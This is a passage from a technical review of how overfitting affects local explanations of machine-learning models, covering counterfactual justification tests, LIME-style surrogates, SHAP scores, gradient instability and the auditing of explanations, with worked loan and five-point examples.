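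Giorgi and Silvestri then tried to reduce overfitting by increasing these distances. Their method, CF-Reg, subtracts a multiple of the average distance from the training loss, so that training favours models whose counterfactuals are further away. For logistic regression on the water data, average test accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2%, compared with 67.6% for the best standard method. For a neural network on the same data, it rose from 67.6% to 68.0%, compared with 67.9% for the standard methods. On a dataset of speech sounds, logistic regression did slightly worse with CF-Reg than with no regularisation. Increasing the distances can evidently help a model generalise, but the benefit varies a lot.

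"Margin" can also refer to two quantities that move in opposite directions. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) distinguishes the minimum margin, which belongs to the training example closest to the boundary, from the average margin over all examples. In its experiments, the minimum kept rising and the average kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. Suppose four examples have margins of 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. If training moves the boundary so that all four margins become 0.4, the minimum quadruples while the average falls from about 0.78 to 0.4. Veglianti and colleagues cite this work as proof that average margins fall during training, but Wu and Yu report only a tension between the two margins on real datasets and explicitly do not claim that they always conflict.

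Margins may be a poor way to compare different models, even if they usually shrink as a particular model trains. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton and Theunissen (2023) found that the distance from an input to the boundary does not generally predict how well a network generalises. It became a good predictor only when they restricted the search to suitable directions. This is the constrained margin that later outperformed fragmentation on the same benchmark. The ε-VCP samples all directions equally, so it is closer to the unrestricted margin, which was the weaker predictor.

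Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how easily a search finds counterfactuals. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) used pretrained networks to convert images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They searched for counterfactuals among the embeddings, stopping after a fixed number of steps. When they retrained the classifier from different random starting points, its accuracy on film reviews was the same to two decimal places, but the share of successful searches varied by 33 percentage points. On film posters paired with plot summaries, accuracy varied by 2 points and the success rate by 59 points for one combination of networks. The effect was sometimes small, and the success rate for one chest X-ray network varied by 6 points.

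Gemou and colleagues also varied the penalty on large weights, which moved the boundary nearer to or further from the data. Searches succeeded less often when the boundary was further away, but accuracy hardly changed. Part of this effect may come from the search itself. In a linear classifier, the length of each step is proportional to the weights, so the search moves a shorter distance before stopping when the weights are smaller. Still, the finding makes it hard to use the ease of finding counterfactuals as a measure of overfitting, because that ease can change greatly while performance on new data stays the same.

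Gemou and colleagues also measure the distance from an input to the 20th nearest training example of the class the search is aiming for. This distance and the margin together predicted the outcome of a search better than the margin alone. They also separate "supported" changes of class, which end near such examples, from "unsupported" ones. This distinction is based on distance rather than connection. A linear classifier keeps each class in one connected region, so even the counterfactuals they call unsupported would normally count as justified in the embedding space.

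### Testing counterfactual methods in risky areas

Local Risk Assessment estimates how much of the nearby counterfactual space is unjustified, but a method may return counterfactuals from that part of the space more or less often than its size suggests. Laugel therefore devised a second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, which checks whether the counterfactual a method returns is justified.

1. Run Local Risk Assessment on an input *x* and continue only if its score *R* is at least 0.25, which means that at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactual space is unjustified.
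2. Use the method under test to generate a counterfactual *e*.
3. Find the correctly classified training example of *e*'s class that is closest to *e*, and call it *b*₀. Sample points from the ball around *e* that just reaches *b*₀, and keep those that the classifier puts in the same class as *e*.
4. Cluster the points with DBSCAN. If *e* and *b*₀ end up in the same cluster, *e* is justified.
5. Otherwise, extend the search to the next closest training example of that class and repeat. If no such example connects to *e*, it is unjustified.

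In the five-point example, the test would find the nearest counterfactual unjustified, because neither red example connects to the corner.

Laugel trained random forests on five datasets and applied the test to three methods. The first, Growing Spheres, looks for the closest point of another class. Laugel used only its search stage and left out a later step that reduces the number of changed features, since that step could move the answer into a different region. The second, HCLS, moves towards the point where the model is most confident in the other class. Laugel limited its search to the distance between *x* and the nearest training example that the forest puts in another class, so it could always reach a justified region.

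The third method, LORE-I, is Laugel's adaptation of LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations). LORE samples points around *x*, fits a decision tree to the classifier's outputs for them, and looks for the rule that changes the tree's prediction by altering the fewest features. LORE-I turns that rule into a single point and checks that the original classifier puts it in a different class from *x*. If the point fails this check, LORE-I tries random points that satisfy the rule until one passes.

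The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were justified, with their average distance from *x* in brackets.

| Dataset | Growing Spheres | HCLS | LORE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.67 (0.48) | 0.83 (0.45) | 0.83 (1.19) |
| Boston Housing | 0.84 (0.84) | 0.86 (1.99) | 1.00 (1.58) |
| German Credit | 0.59 (0.82) | 0.65 (1.78) | 1.00 (1.57) |
| Online news | 0.30 (1.68) | 0.46 (1.81) | 0.77 (1.74) |
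| Recidivism | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.98 (1.23) |
| Average | 0.62 (0.90) | 0.74 (1.38) | 0.91 (1.46) |

Growing Spheres had the lowest proportion of justified counterfactuals on every dataset, with only 30% on the news data. Laugel's thesis gives an example of its advice on that dataset elsewhere. For a classifier to predict that an article about Apple's app store would be popular, the article's keywords needed a record of about 4,600 more shares, and the least popular article it linked to needed 788 more. A reader couldn't tell from such a statement whether any real article supported it.

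These figures apply only to inputs that Local Risk Assessment had already flagged, so they overstate the risk for a typical input. Because of the flagging threshold, a counterfactual picked uniformly from the ball around one of these inputs would be justified at most 75% of the time. Growing Spheres reached 84% on Boston Housing, so it avoided unjustified regions better there than random picking would. The news result deserves the least weight, because both tests become unreliable with nearly 60 features, and Vulnerability Evaluation counts any connection it fails to find as evidence that the counterfactual is unjustified.

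In the earlier paper *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel and colleagues report justified shares of 0.63 to 0.94 for Growing Spheres, 0.63 to 0.95 for HCLS and 0.70 to 1.00 for the adapted version of LORE. The figures for half-moons and the Boston forest match those in the thesis, but on Recidivism the paper gives Growing Spheres 0.94 and the thesis gives it 0.70, for reasons that are unclear. With the paper's figure, Growing Spheres and HCLS do equally well on Recidivism, and the adapted LORE is only four points ahead. Both sets of results show that counterfactual methods can return unjustified answers, but the size of the difference between methods is uncertain.

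The share also depends on the classifier. When Laugel and colleagues replaced the Boston forest with a support vector machine, the share rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for Growing Spheres and from 0.86 to 0.95 for HCLS.

### The trade-off between closeness and justification

The nearest justified counterfactual is at least as far from *x* as the nearest counterfactual overall, because justified counterfactuals are a subset of all counterfactuals. It is no farther from *x* than the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class, because that example is itself a justified counterfactual.

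Laugel's averages fit this trade-off. Growing Spheres' counterfactuals were the closest and the least often justified, while LORE-I's were the most distant and the most often justified. Laugel suggests that a method that searches only close to *x* tends to fall into unjustified regions, whereas one that searches further from the boundary may end up nearer to training examples. Laugel and colleagues conclude in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* that methods can limit the problem by making explanations less local.

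The results for individual datasets are less consistent. On Boston Housing, German Credit and the news data, HCLS's counterfactuals were further from *x* than LORE-I's, but fewer were justified. On half-moons, HCLS's counterfactuals were slightly closer than those from Growing Spheres, yet more were justified. The three methods also differ in ways other than distance. LORE-I uses a decision tree fitted to a sample of points, and a small tree may miss a pocket that contains few of them. This could explain LORE-I's high scores even if distance had no benefit.

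Moving a counterfactual further away helps justify it only if it reaches a region that contains suitable examples. In the five-point example, going further right never leaves the unsupported corner. The same can happen in the remote regions of a Gaussian-kernel machine.

How much the extra distance burdens the recipient depends on what they would have to change. An applicant might prefer advice to seek a £12,000 rise over advice to seek an £8,000 rise if past approvals support only the larger rise. But if the bank keeps using the same model, the smaller rise would be enough to secure the loan. The more distant counterfactual is therefore easiest to justify when the bank may retrain the model before the applicant returns, or when the applicant wants to know what past borrowers with approved loans had in common.

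### Why high confidence did not protect HCLS

HCLS returned unjustified counterfactuals in about a quarter of the risky cases, even though it looks for points where the model's confidence is high. Laugel had expected confidence and justification to be connected. On half-moons, one of its counterfactuals landed inside the square pocket of a forest with three trees. Laugel infers that confidence is high in some unconnected regions and leaves the question for further research.

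This result is less surprising because a forest's confidence in a class is commonly the share of its trees that vote for that class, and every tree votes everywhere, including where it has no training examples. In the five-point forest, this share is the same in the empty corner as at the red training examples, so confidence would not guide HCLS toward the justified area.

Suppose the forest were slightly larger, with two copies of Tree A, two of Tree B and one of Tree C. It would still classify all five training examples correctly. Each red example would get three red votes out of five, but in the empty corner all four copies of Trees A and B would vote red. The model would therefore be 80% confident in the corner and only 60% confident at the red training examples. Because HCLS looks for the highest confidence, it would choose the pocket in the corner over the justified area on the left.

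The errors of Trees A and B overlap in the corner, where they look like agreement between the trees. But in a real forest, high confidence often reflects many similar examples, so it may still be a useful rough guide.

### Two readings of an easy counterfactual

Veglianti and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and explainability, in which an overfitted model predicts new cases less well but is easier to explain because a small change to the input is more likely to reverse its prediction. Laugel's results suggest the opposite view, since the method that looks for the nearest counterfactual returned the most unjustified ones.

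The two groups use different standards for a good counterfactual. Veglianti and colleagues count any nearby point with a different predicted class as valid. They call plausibility critical but separate from their investigation. Laugel also requires a connection to a correctly classified training example. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same model, which could have many counterfactuals close to each input but little support for them in the data. In practice, Giorgi and Silvestri's work on CF-Reg is closer to Laugel's view. They treat counterfactuals that are "too easy" to find as a warning of overfitting and train the model to push them farther from the input.

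The ε-VCP measures explainability only in a limited sense. It shows how many nearby changes would reverse a prediction, but a person may learn little from any of them. Laugel demonstrated this with a support vector machine trained to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. To change a prediction from 8 to 9, Growing Spheres altered pixels all over the image and produced a noisy version of the original digit, although one would expect the change to involve opening the lower loop. The counterfactual was valid because the prediction changed, but it did not show what makes a digit an 8 or a 9.

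A close counterfactual is still useful when the boundary is in the right place. An applicant who narrowly misses a reasonable income threshold should receive a counterfactual with a small rise in income, and a larger margin there would not necessarily make the advice better. An easy counterfactual is suspect only if overfitting has brought the boundary close. Measuring both the ε-VCP and the justified share as a model trains would show how often this happens, but no published experiment appears to have done so.

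Even that experiment would miss one effect of overfitting, which is that fitting a wrong label can create a closer but misleading counterfactual. Suppose a bank refused an applicant, and the nearest applicant it actually approved is 0.6 away. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the bank's records gives the refused applicant a margin of at least 0.3, because every point within 0.3 is closer to that applicant than to any approved one. If a clerk then wrongly records an approval for someone only 0.1 away, with no other records nearby, the margin falls to 0.05. The new counterfactual lies in a noise island around the mistake. It is easier to find, and it counts as justified despite the wrong label. The applicant would be advised to become more like someone the bank meant to refuse.

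## What overfitting does to surrogate models and feature attributions

An empty pocket makes a counterfactual explanation misleading only if the search ends inside it. But surrogates and feature attributions combine the classifier's outputs at many inputs, so a pocket can change the explanation even though it shows no point inside the pocket.

### Fitting a line across the corner

In the five-point example, let the forest's output be 1 for red and 0 for blue. A simple surrogate for *x* = (0.5, 0.8) is the linear function that best fits the output at all points within 0.4 of *x*, with equal weight on each. LIME would draw a random sample and give nearby points more weight, but the equal-weight version allows an exact calculation. Because a disc is symmetric, the slope for *x*₁ is

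∫ (*x*₁ − 0.5) · *f* / ∫ (*x*₁ − 0.5)²,

with both integrals running over the disc. The denominator is π*r*⁴/4, or about 0.0201 for a radius *r* of 0.4. In the numerator, the empty red corner contributes +0.0267, and the red area on the left, which contains a training example, contributes −0.0223. The slope is therefore +0.22, so the surrogate suggests that raising *x*₁ makes a red prediction more likely. If the corner were blue and nothing else changed, the slope would be −1.11.

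The ranking of the features changes too. The slope for *x*₂ is +0.59 with the red corner and +0.23 with a blue one. With the pocket, *x*₂ looks like the more influential feature, but without it *x*₁ has almost five times the influence of *x*₂. Adding two copies of Tree C to the forest turns the corner blue and produces a similar result. The slope for *x*₁ becomes −1.38, which is steeper than when only the corner changes, because the larger forest also predicts red in slightly more of the left-hand side.

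The width of the neighbourhood determines how much the pocket matters. The table gives the slope for *x*₁ at several widths.

| Neighbourhood of (0.5, 0.8) | Red corner | Blue corner |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Radius 0.2 | +1.23 | 0 |
| Radius 0.3 | +0.54 | −1.09 |
| Radius 0.4 | +0.22 | −1.11 |
| Whole unit square | +0.45 | −0.03 |

Within 0.15 of *x*, every prediction is blue, so the surrogate is flat. At a radius of 0.2, the corner is the only red area in the disc, so the surrogate reflects only the corner. At 0.4, the red area on the left cancels most of the corner's effect. Widening the neighbourhood further doesn't remove the effect, because the corner takes up about an eighth of the unit square.

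The effect of a smaller pocket does average out as the disc grows. A pocket of area *a* that lies entirely inside the disc, with its centre a distance *h* to the right of *x*, adds 4*ah*/(π*r*⁴) to the slope. A square pocket with sides of 0.05, centred 0.15 to the right, adds 0.30 at a radius of 0.2 but only 0.02 at a radius of 0.4. With *d* features, the contribution is inversely proportional to *r*ᵈ⁺², so doubling the radius divides it by 16 with two features and by 4,096 with ten.

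A wide neighbourhood can mislead too, because the surrogate can average away a real pattern near *x*, such as a threshold that applies only to applicants with large loans. Its slope also depends on inputs that have little to do with the case being explained.

### SHAP scores and mixed inputs

SHAP can reach the corner from an input far away from it. Suppose the input to explain is the red training example (0.8, 0.1), and the only background record is the other red example, (0.1, 0.8). The calculation needs the forest's output at four inputs:

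- Neither feature fixed: (0.1, 0.8), which is red, so *v* = 1.
- Only *x*₁ fixed: (0.8, 0.8), which lies in the empty corner and is red, so *v* = 1.
- Only *x*₂ fixed: (0.1, 0.1), which is blue, so *v* = 0.
- Both fixed: (0.8, 0.1), which is red, so *v* = 1.

Fixing *x*₁ first changes the output by 0, and fixing it second changes the output by 1, so *x*₁ scores ½(0 + 1) = +0.5. Likewise, *x*₂ scores ½(−1 + 0) = −0.5. If the corner were blue, fixing *x*₁ first would change the output by −1, and both scores would be 0. The two features appear to have strong, opposite effects only because of the forest's prediction at the corner, an input unlike any of its training examples.

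A larger background sample weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With all five training examples as the background, *x*₁ scores 0.5 and *x*₂ scores 0.1. With a blue corner, each scores 0.3. The total is 0.6 in both cases because the forest's output is 1 at this input and averages 0.4 over the background. The corner affects only how SHAP divides the total, so checking that the scores add up cannot reveal the problem.

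A counterfactual search from the same input would probably not reach the corner, because the nearest change of class is at *x*₁ = 0.65, 0.15 away, while the corner is 0.55 away. So even if a model's counterfactuals are justified, its SHAP scores may still depend on unsupported predictions.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that methods which change related features separately often give the model's outputs in areas with little or no training data as much weight as its outputs for realistic records. Conditional SHAP avoids this by filling in only plausible values, but it can give a score to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is related to one the model does use.

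SHAP scores can also depend on predictions supported by only a few training records. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the scores could move if a tree kept its splits but received a few more training records with unknown labels. If a leaf holds *N* records, *n* of them approved, its output is *n*/*N*. After *m* more records, the output can range from *n*/(*N* + *m*) to (*n* + *m*)/(*N* + *m*). For a leaf with four approvals out of five, two extra records give a range of 0.57 to 0.86. For a leaf with 400 out of 500, the range is only 0.797 to 0.801. A tree's SHAP scores are weighted sums of its leaf outputs, so small leaves can make them unstable.

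For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, the absolute scores were 0.137 for glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. With two extra records placed in the worst possible leaves, the scores could range from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, although both remain clearly ahead of age. The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because new records could also change where the tree splits.

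### Gradients on a jagged function

A gradient explanation describes an area only as large as the one over which the slope stays roughly constant. Suppose a model's output is

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*).

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, so the function is almost the same as the straight line *f*(*x*) = *x*. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), which can go from 11 to −9 when *x* changes by about 0.003. A gradient explanation could show the feature strongly raising the output for one applicant and strongly lowering it for another who is almost identical.

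SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Its result depends on the width of the noise, much as LIME's depends on its own width, and it removes the ripple only if the noise is wide enough. The average slope is almost exactly 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but still ranges from about −5 to 7 when the standard deviation is 0.001.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) connects this instability to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. It shows that, for a simplified single-layer model, curvature controls how much plain gradients and Integrated Gradients can vary between nearby inputs. In the ripple example, the curvature reaches 10,000, compared with zero for the straight line.

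*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) cites evidence that gradient maps, which show how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel of an image, can also differ greatly between networks trained on separate samples of the same population. Changing only the random starting point of training can have the same effect. Smoothing made the maps more consistent between training sets, but the smoothed maps could differ considerably from the original gradients. A smoothed map is therefore more stable, but it describes the model's behavior in an area around the image and is less exact at the image itself.

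Overfitting may contribute to this jaggedness, since Gamba and colleagues found the sharpest changes in loss near the interpolation threshold. They did not measure the stability of explanations, so the link to gradient explanations is plausible but indirect.

### Importance on training data and test data

A well-known demonstration of how overfitting affects feature importance comes from the *Feature Importance* chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Molnar generated 200 records with 50 random features and a numerical target unrelated to any of them, then trained a support vector machine to predict the target. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on the test data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean.

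Molnar then measured permutation importance, the increase in error after shuffling one feature's values among the records. Many features appeared important on the training data, because shuffling them disrupted the patterns the model had memorised. Almost none appeared important when he used the test data, because the model's predictions there were already no better than guessing.

Computing permutation importance, a global measure, on test data can show that a memorised pattern fails on new records, because the measure compares the model's predictions with the true values. Test data does not help local explanations in the same way, because LIME, SHAP and gradients use only the model's outputs. If an overfitted model gives a new applicant an output far from the average, the SHAP scores must add up to that difference, whether or not the output is correct.

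In a later version of their article, Molnar and colleagues contrast the two kinds of measure by fitting XGBoost to pure noise. Permutation importance on test data indicated that no feature mattered, while SHAP still assigned importance to the features that the model used. Every nonzero SHAP score in such a model reflects memorised noise, because the best prediction is the same for every data point.

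It can still matter whether the case being explained was in the training set. Loecher (2020), *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, identified a bias in SHAP values for forests that comes from including the records used to grow the trees. Suppose a clerk wrongly recorded an applicant as approved, and similar applicants' true chance of approval equals the overall average of 0.4. If the model reproduces the mistake and outputs 1 for this applicant, SHAP must distribute 0.6 among the features, although none of them made approval more likely than average.

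### Direct tests of attributions

Few experiments have measured attributions while deliberately varying overfitting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) came closest in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, where they tested whether importance scores could separate relevant features from noise. They generated 1,000 records with 50 features, only five of which affected the outcome, and grew forests of 100 trees with a minimum leaf size of either one record or 100. They repeated the comparison with real genomic measurements and artificial outcomes.

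The table shows how well average SHAP scores separated relevant features from noise features, as measured by AUC. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen noise feature.

| Data and task | Leaves of at least 1 record | Leaves of at least 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, classification | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Simulated, regression | 0.33 | 0.46 |
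| Genomic, classification | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Genomic, regression | 0.96 | 0.97 |

SHAP did better with larger leaves in all four cases, as expected if a close fit gives noise features undeserved importance. But overfitting cannot be the only problem, because in the simulated regression SHAP ranked noise features above relevant ones more often than not, even with large leaves. Li and colleagues deliberately made this task hard by choosing relevant features with few distinct values, since trees tend to favour features with more places to split. The signal was also very weak.

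The experiment is also indirect evidence about local explanations. Li and colleagues averaged SHAP scores over many records, so errors in individual explanations could be larger or smaller than the averages suggest. Leaf size is a proxy for overfitting, as tree depth was in Laugel's experiments.

Other comparisons are weaker. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) compares original and regularised models trained on 208 examples to predict malnutrition levels. Regularising a random forest raised a composite trust score from 0.850 to 0.871 for SHAP and from 0.756 to 0.771 for LIME. The forest's AUC fell only from 0.999 to 0.994, so there is little sign that the original forest had overfitted.

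*The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tracked image classifiers during training with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced a prediction. The maps covered whole objects early in training, then narrowed to single details as the gap between training and test performance grew. The networks may have begun to rely on peculiarities of the training images, but the narrowing could also be a normal result of learning, since a beak may be the best way to recognise a bird. Both the maps and the gap change with training time, so the fact that they changed together doesn't show which explanation is right.

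A more direct experiment would be to mislabel some training records, fit several versions of a model with different amounts of regularisation, compare their LIME and SHAP explanations for the same new cases, and report each version's test error.

### How simple a model must be

Mathematical results are clearer than these experiments, although they concern model complexity rather than overfitting itself. Günther and colleagues ask how much a person learns about a model from one local explanation. They start with the set of functions that the person considers possible given the model's prediction at *x*. They call an explanation informative if ruling out the functions that conflict with it reduces the set's Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well functions in the set can match random labels, so a set with high complexity contains functions capable of severe overfitting.

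How much a person can learn from a gradient explanation depends on what they already know about the model. Someone who knows that the model is linear can work out its output everywhere from the slope and the prediction at *x*. If they know only that it is differentiable, the slope at *x* does not restrict the labels at any finite set of other points, so the set of models that remain possible is as complex as before.

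A limit on curvature is an intermediate case. If the curvature never exceeds *M*, predicting the output at a distance *t* from the slope at *x* gives an error of at most *Mt*²/2. At a distance of 0.01, the maximum error is 0.00005 when *M* is 1, but 0.5 when *M* is 10,000, the curvature of the ripple example. An error that large would make the prediction almost useless for an output between 0 and 1.

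Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is about shallow enough ones. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Limits on depth and rate of change also restrict how closely a model can follow individual training examples, so they tend to reduce overfitting too. But a deep tree may predict new cases well even if a person could learn little about it from its SHAP scores without knowing more about the tree.

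One solution is for the developer to state that an explanation holds throughout a region around *x*, which an outsider may then want to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who receives a sample of cases with their predictions and explanations. The auditor tests each explanation on other cases from the same region, so the sample must be large enough for most regions to contain several cases. They found that the amount of data the audit needs depends mainly on the size of the regions.

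The required sample can grow very quickly with the number of features. Suppose records are spread evenly over a unit cube, and an explanation covers a fifth of the range of each feature. The region it covers contains 4% of the records when there are two features, but only about one in ten million when there are ten. Real data are usually more concentrated, but the audit still needs a larger sample if explanations have to cover smaller regions to stay accurate around isolated pockets.

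*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact result that applies to anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and less than six months in the job", where most cases that meet it receive the same prediction. Checking anchors means estimating the average prediction in many neighbourhoods. Even an auditor who knows the classifier completely needs data to do this, because the average depends on how common different cases are.

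For a known classifier, the amount of data the auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the largest set of cases in which no case lies in another's neighbourhood and every neighbourhood contains both classes. If every neighbourhood contained only one class, the auditor could work out the averages without any data. Many scattered islands and pockets would tend to put both classes into more neighbourhoods and so increase the amount of data needed.

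### Other causes of unstable attributions

Attributions can change for reasons unrelated to overfitting, the simplest being sampling noise. LIME and the standard SHAP estimator use random samples, so they can give different scores for the same prediction of the same model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this by training a random forest on census data, freezing it, and repeatedly explaining its predictions for 120 people. LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's.

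Patel also replaced people's exact ages with broad age bands in six ways. In four of the six, LIME's score for age changed no more than it did when Patel ran LIME again with exact ages. Without the repeated runs, one might have attributed these changes to the age bands. Drawing more samples reduces this variation between runs but has no effect on a pocket in the model.

Correlated features are a second cause. Suppose a bank records both annual income and monthly income. One model could use only the annual figure and another only the monthly figure, and they would make identical predictions for every real applicant. SHAP would attribute the effect of income entirely to annual income in the first model and entirely to monthly income in the second, even if neither model had overfitted.

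*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for strongly related features. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same across models must misrepresent at least one of them or declare a tie. For a pair of interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their results concern global rankings, but the example of the two income figures shows that the same ambiguity affects single predictions.

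Models can also disagree because the data support several ways of making good predictions. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether medical shipments travelled by air or by surface transport. The models' average test accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Balfaqih and Arief then compared the top five features for each pair of models, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was only 0.44, about what two lists sharing three features would give.

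The explanations reflected what the models used. Setting the five features with the highest SHAP scores to their average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The disagreement therefore came mostly from differences between the models rather than errors in SHAP.

Attributions can change with how closely a model fits its training data, and this is the hardest case to distinguish from overfitting. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using gene activity, one for each combination of 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets and 100 regularisation strengths. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest.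 The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised models.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain these changes, because the accuracies were nearly equal. Without the accuracy figures, it might have seemed to be the cause, because the changes closely followed the strength of regularisation. A change in attributions is evidence of overfitting only if performance on new data also gets worse, and even then sampling noise or correlated features may account for part of the change.

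## Whether an explanation that reports an artefact is wrong

The bank told the loan applicant that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The model approves the applicant at that income, so the statement is true, even though no past decision supports the approval. Whether such an explanation is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

On one view, a local explanation should describe the model, so one that reveals an unsupported approval is accurate, and useful because it exposes a fault. Laugel accepts part of this view. When Growing Spheres turned an 8 into a 9 by altering pixels all over the image, Laugel noted that post-hoc methods are meant to explain the classifier's decision, not the reality it approximates. The odd result could be evidence that the classifier had learned an inaccurate boundary.

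On the other view, an explanation should convey knowledge that the model learned from data. In Laugel's example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, an explanation that no existing medical case supports may correctly describe what the tool would predict for an imaginary patient, but it gives the physician no reason to treat the real patient differently.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show how the two aims can conflict. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, with a test accuracy above 90%, and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. A search for the closest counterfactual returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that favours confident predictions returned a 9 with odd-looking alterations. The third method, which used a separate model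 of what digits look like, returned an image much more like a real 7. The network gave all three images a high probability of being a 7.

The third image may owe its shape to the separate model, so it could make the network seem to have learned digits better than it has. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should be only as plausible as the classifier permits. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Training* that the model, not the explanation method, is responsible for implausible counterfactuals.

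A similar dispute concerns SHAP. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe interventional SHAP as true to the model because it gives no score to a feature the model ignores, although it runs the model on implausible inputs. They describe conditional SHAP as true to the data. When they explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use. They argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland reject it for risk management.

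### Debugging a model

A developer debugging a model wants to know where it behaves badly, even at inputs unlike any real record. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this a model audit. A counterfactual in the empty corner of the five-point example is useful to an auditor because it shows where the trees' errors overlap. Laugel suggests that post-hoc methods may be better suited to auditing than to explaining decisions to users.

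The errors that matter most in debugging hide or misstate the model's behaviour. A method that returned only plausible counterfactuals would skip the corner, and the developer would never learn about it. Rewarding stable explanations can also hide faults. Laugel and colleagues point out that two nearly identical inputs may have different explanations because the classifier, rather than the explanation method, is erratic. A method that gave every input the same explanation, however wrong, would get a perfect score on the stability measure they discuss.

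The developer still needs data to recognise an artefact, since an income of £45,000 looks sensible to anyone who hasn't checked the bank's records. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, arguing that even debugging requires more than an explanation of the model's function. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. It might treat sex as a sign of future performance, or use it only to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature. To tell which, the developer has to know how the features relate to each other and to performance.

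### Advising a person

An applicant who only wants to get a loan under the current model needs an explanation faithful to that model. Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP scores, then changed as many as ten features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test measured only the model's output, not whether anyone would repay. Because the model was a logistic regression, erratic predictions in regions without training data could not have distorted the result.

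An artefact can mislead even this applicant. Someone told that £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £50,000 would be too, but the bank's model refuses such applicants again above £47,000. The counterfactual is correct about £45,000, but the applicant has mistaken that figure for a threshold.

Following an explanation's advice also takes time. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that by the time an applicant reaches the recommended salary, they may be five years older or may face a different algorithm, which might not repeat an approval that was an artefact of how the first one was fitted.

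Some people, such as the physician who wants the patient to recover, want to change the real outcome and not just the prediction. Support in the data is not enough for this purpose either. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour could change a model's prediction without changing the condition, even if the model had learned a real pattern from thousands of patients. Good advice on changing the outcome requires knowledge of causes, which neither the model nor a justified counterfactual provides.

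### Learning about the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues contrast the auditor, who distrusts the model, with the scientist, who wants to learn from it. For the scientist, a pattern that exists only in the model is an error, even if an explanation describes it accurately. For example, Molnar and colleagues trained a model on noise, and a scientist who took its SHAP scores for discoveries would have been wrong about every feature.

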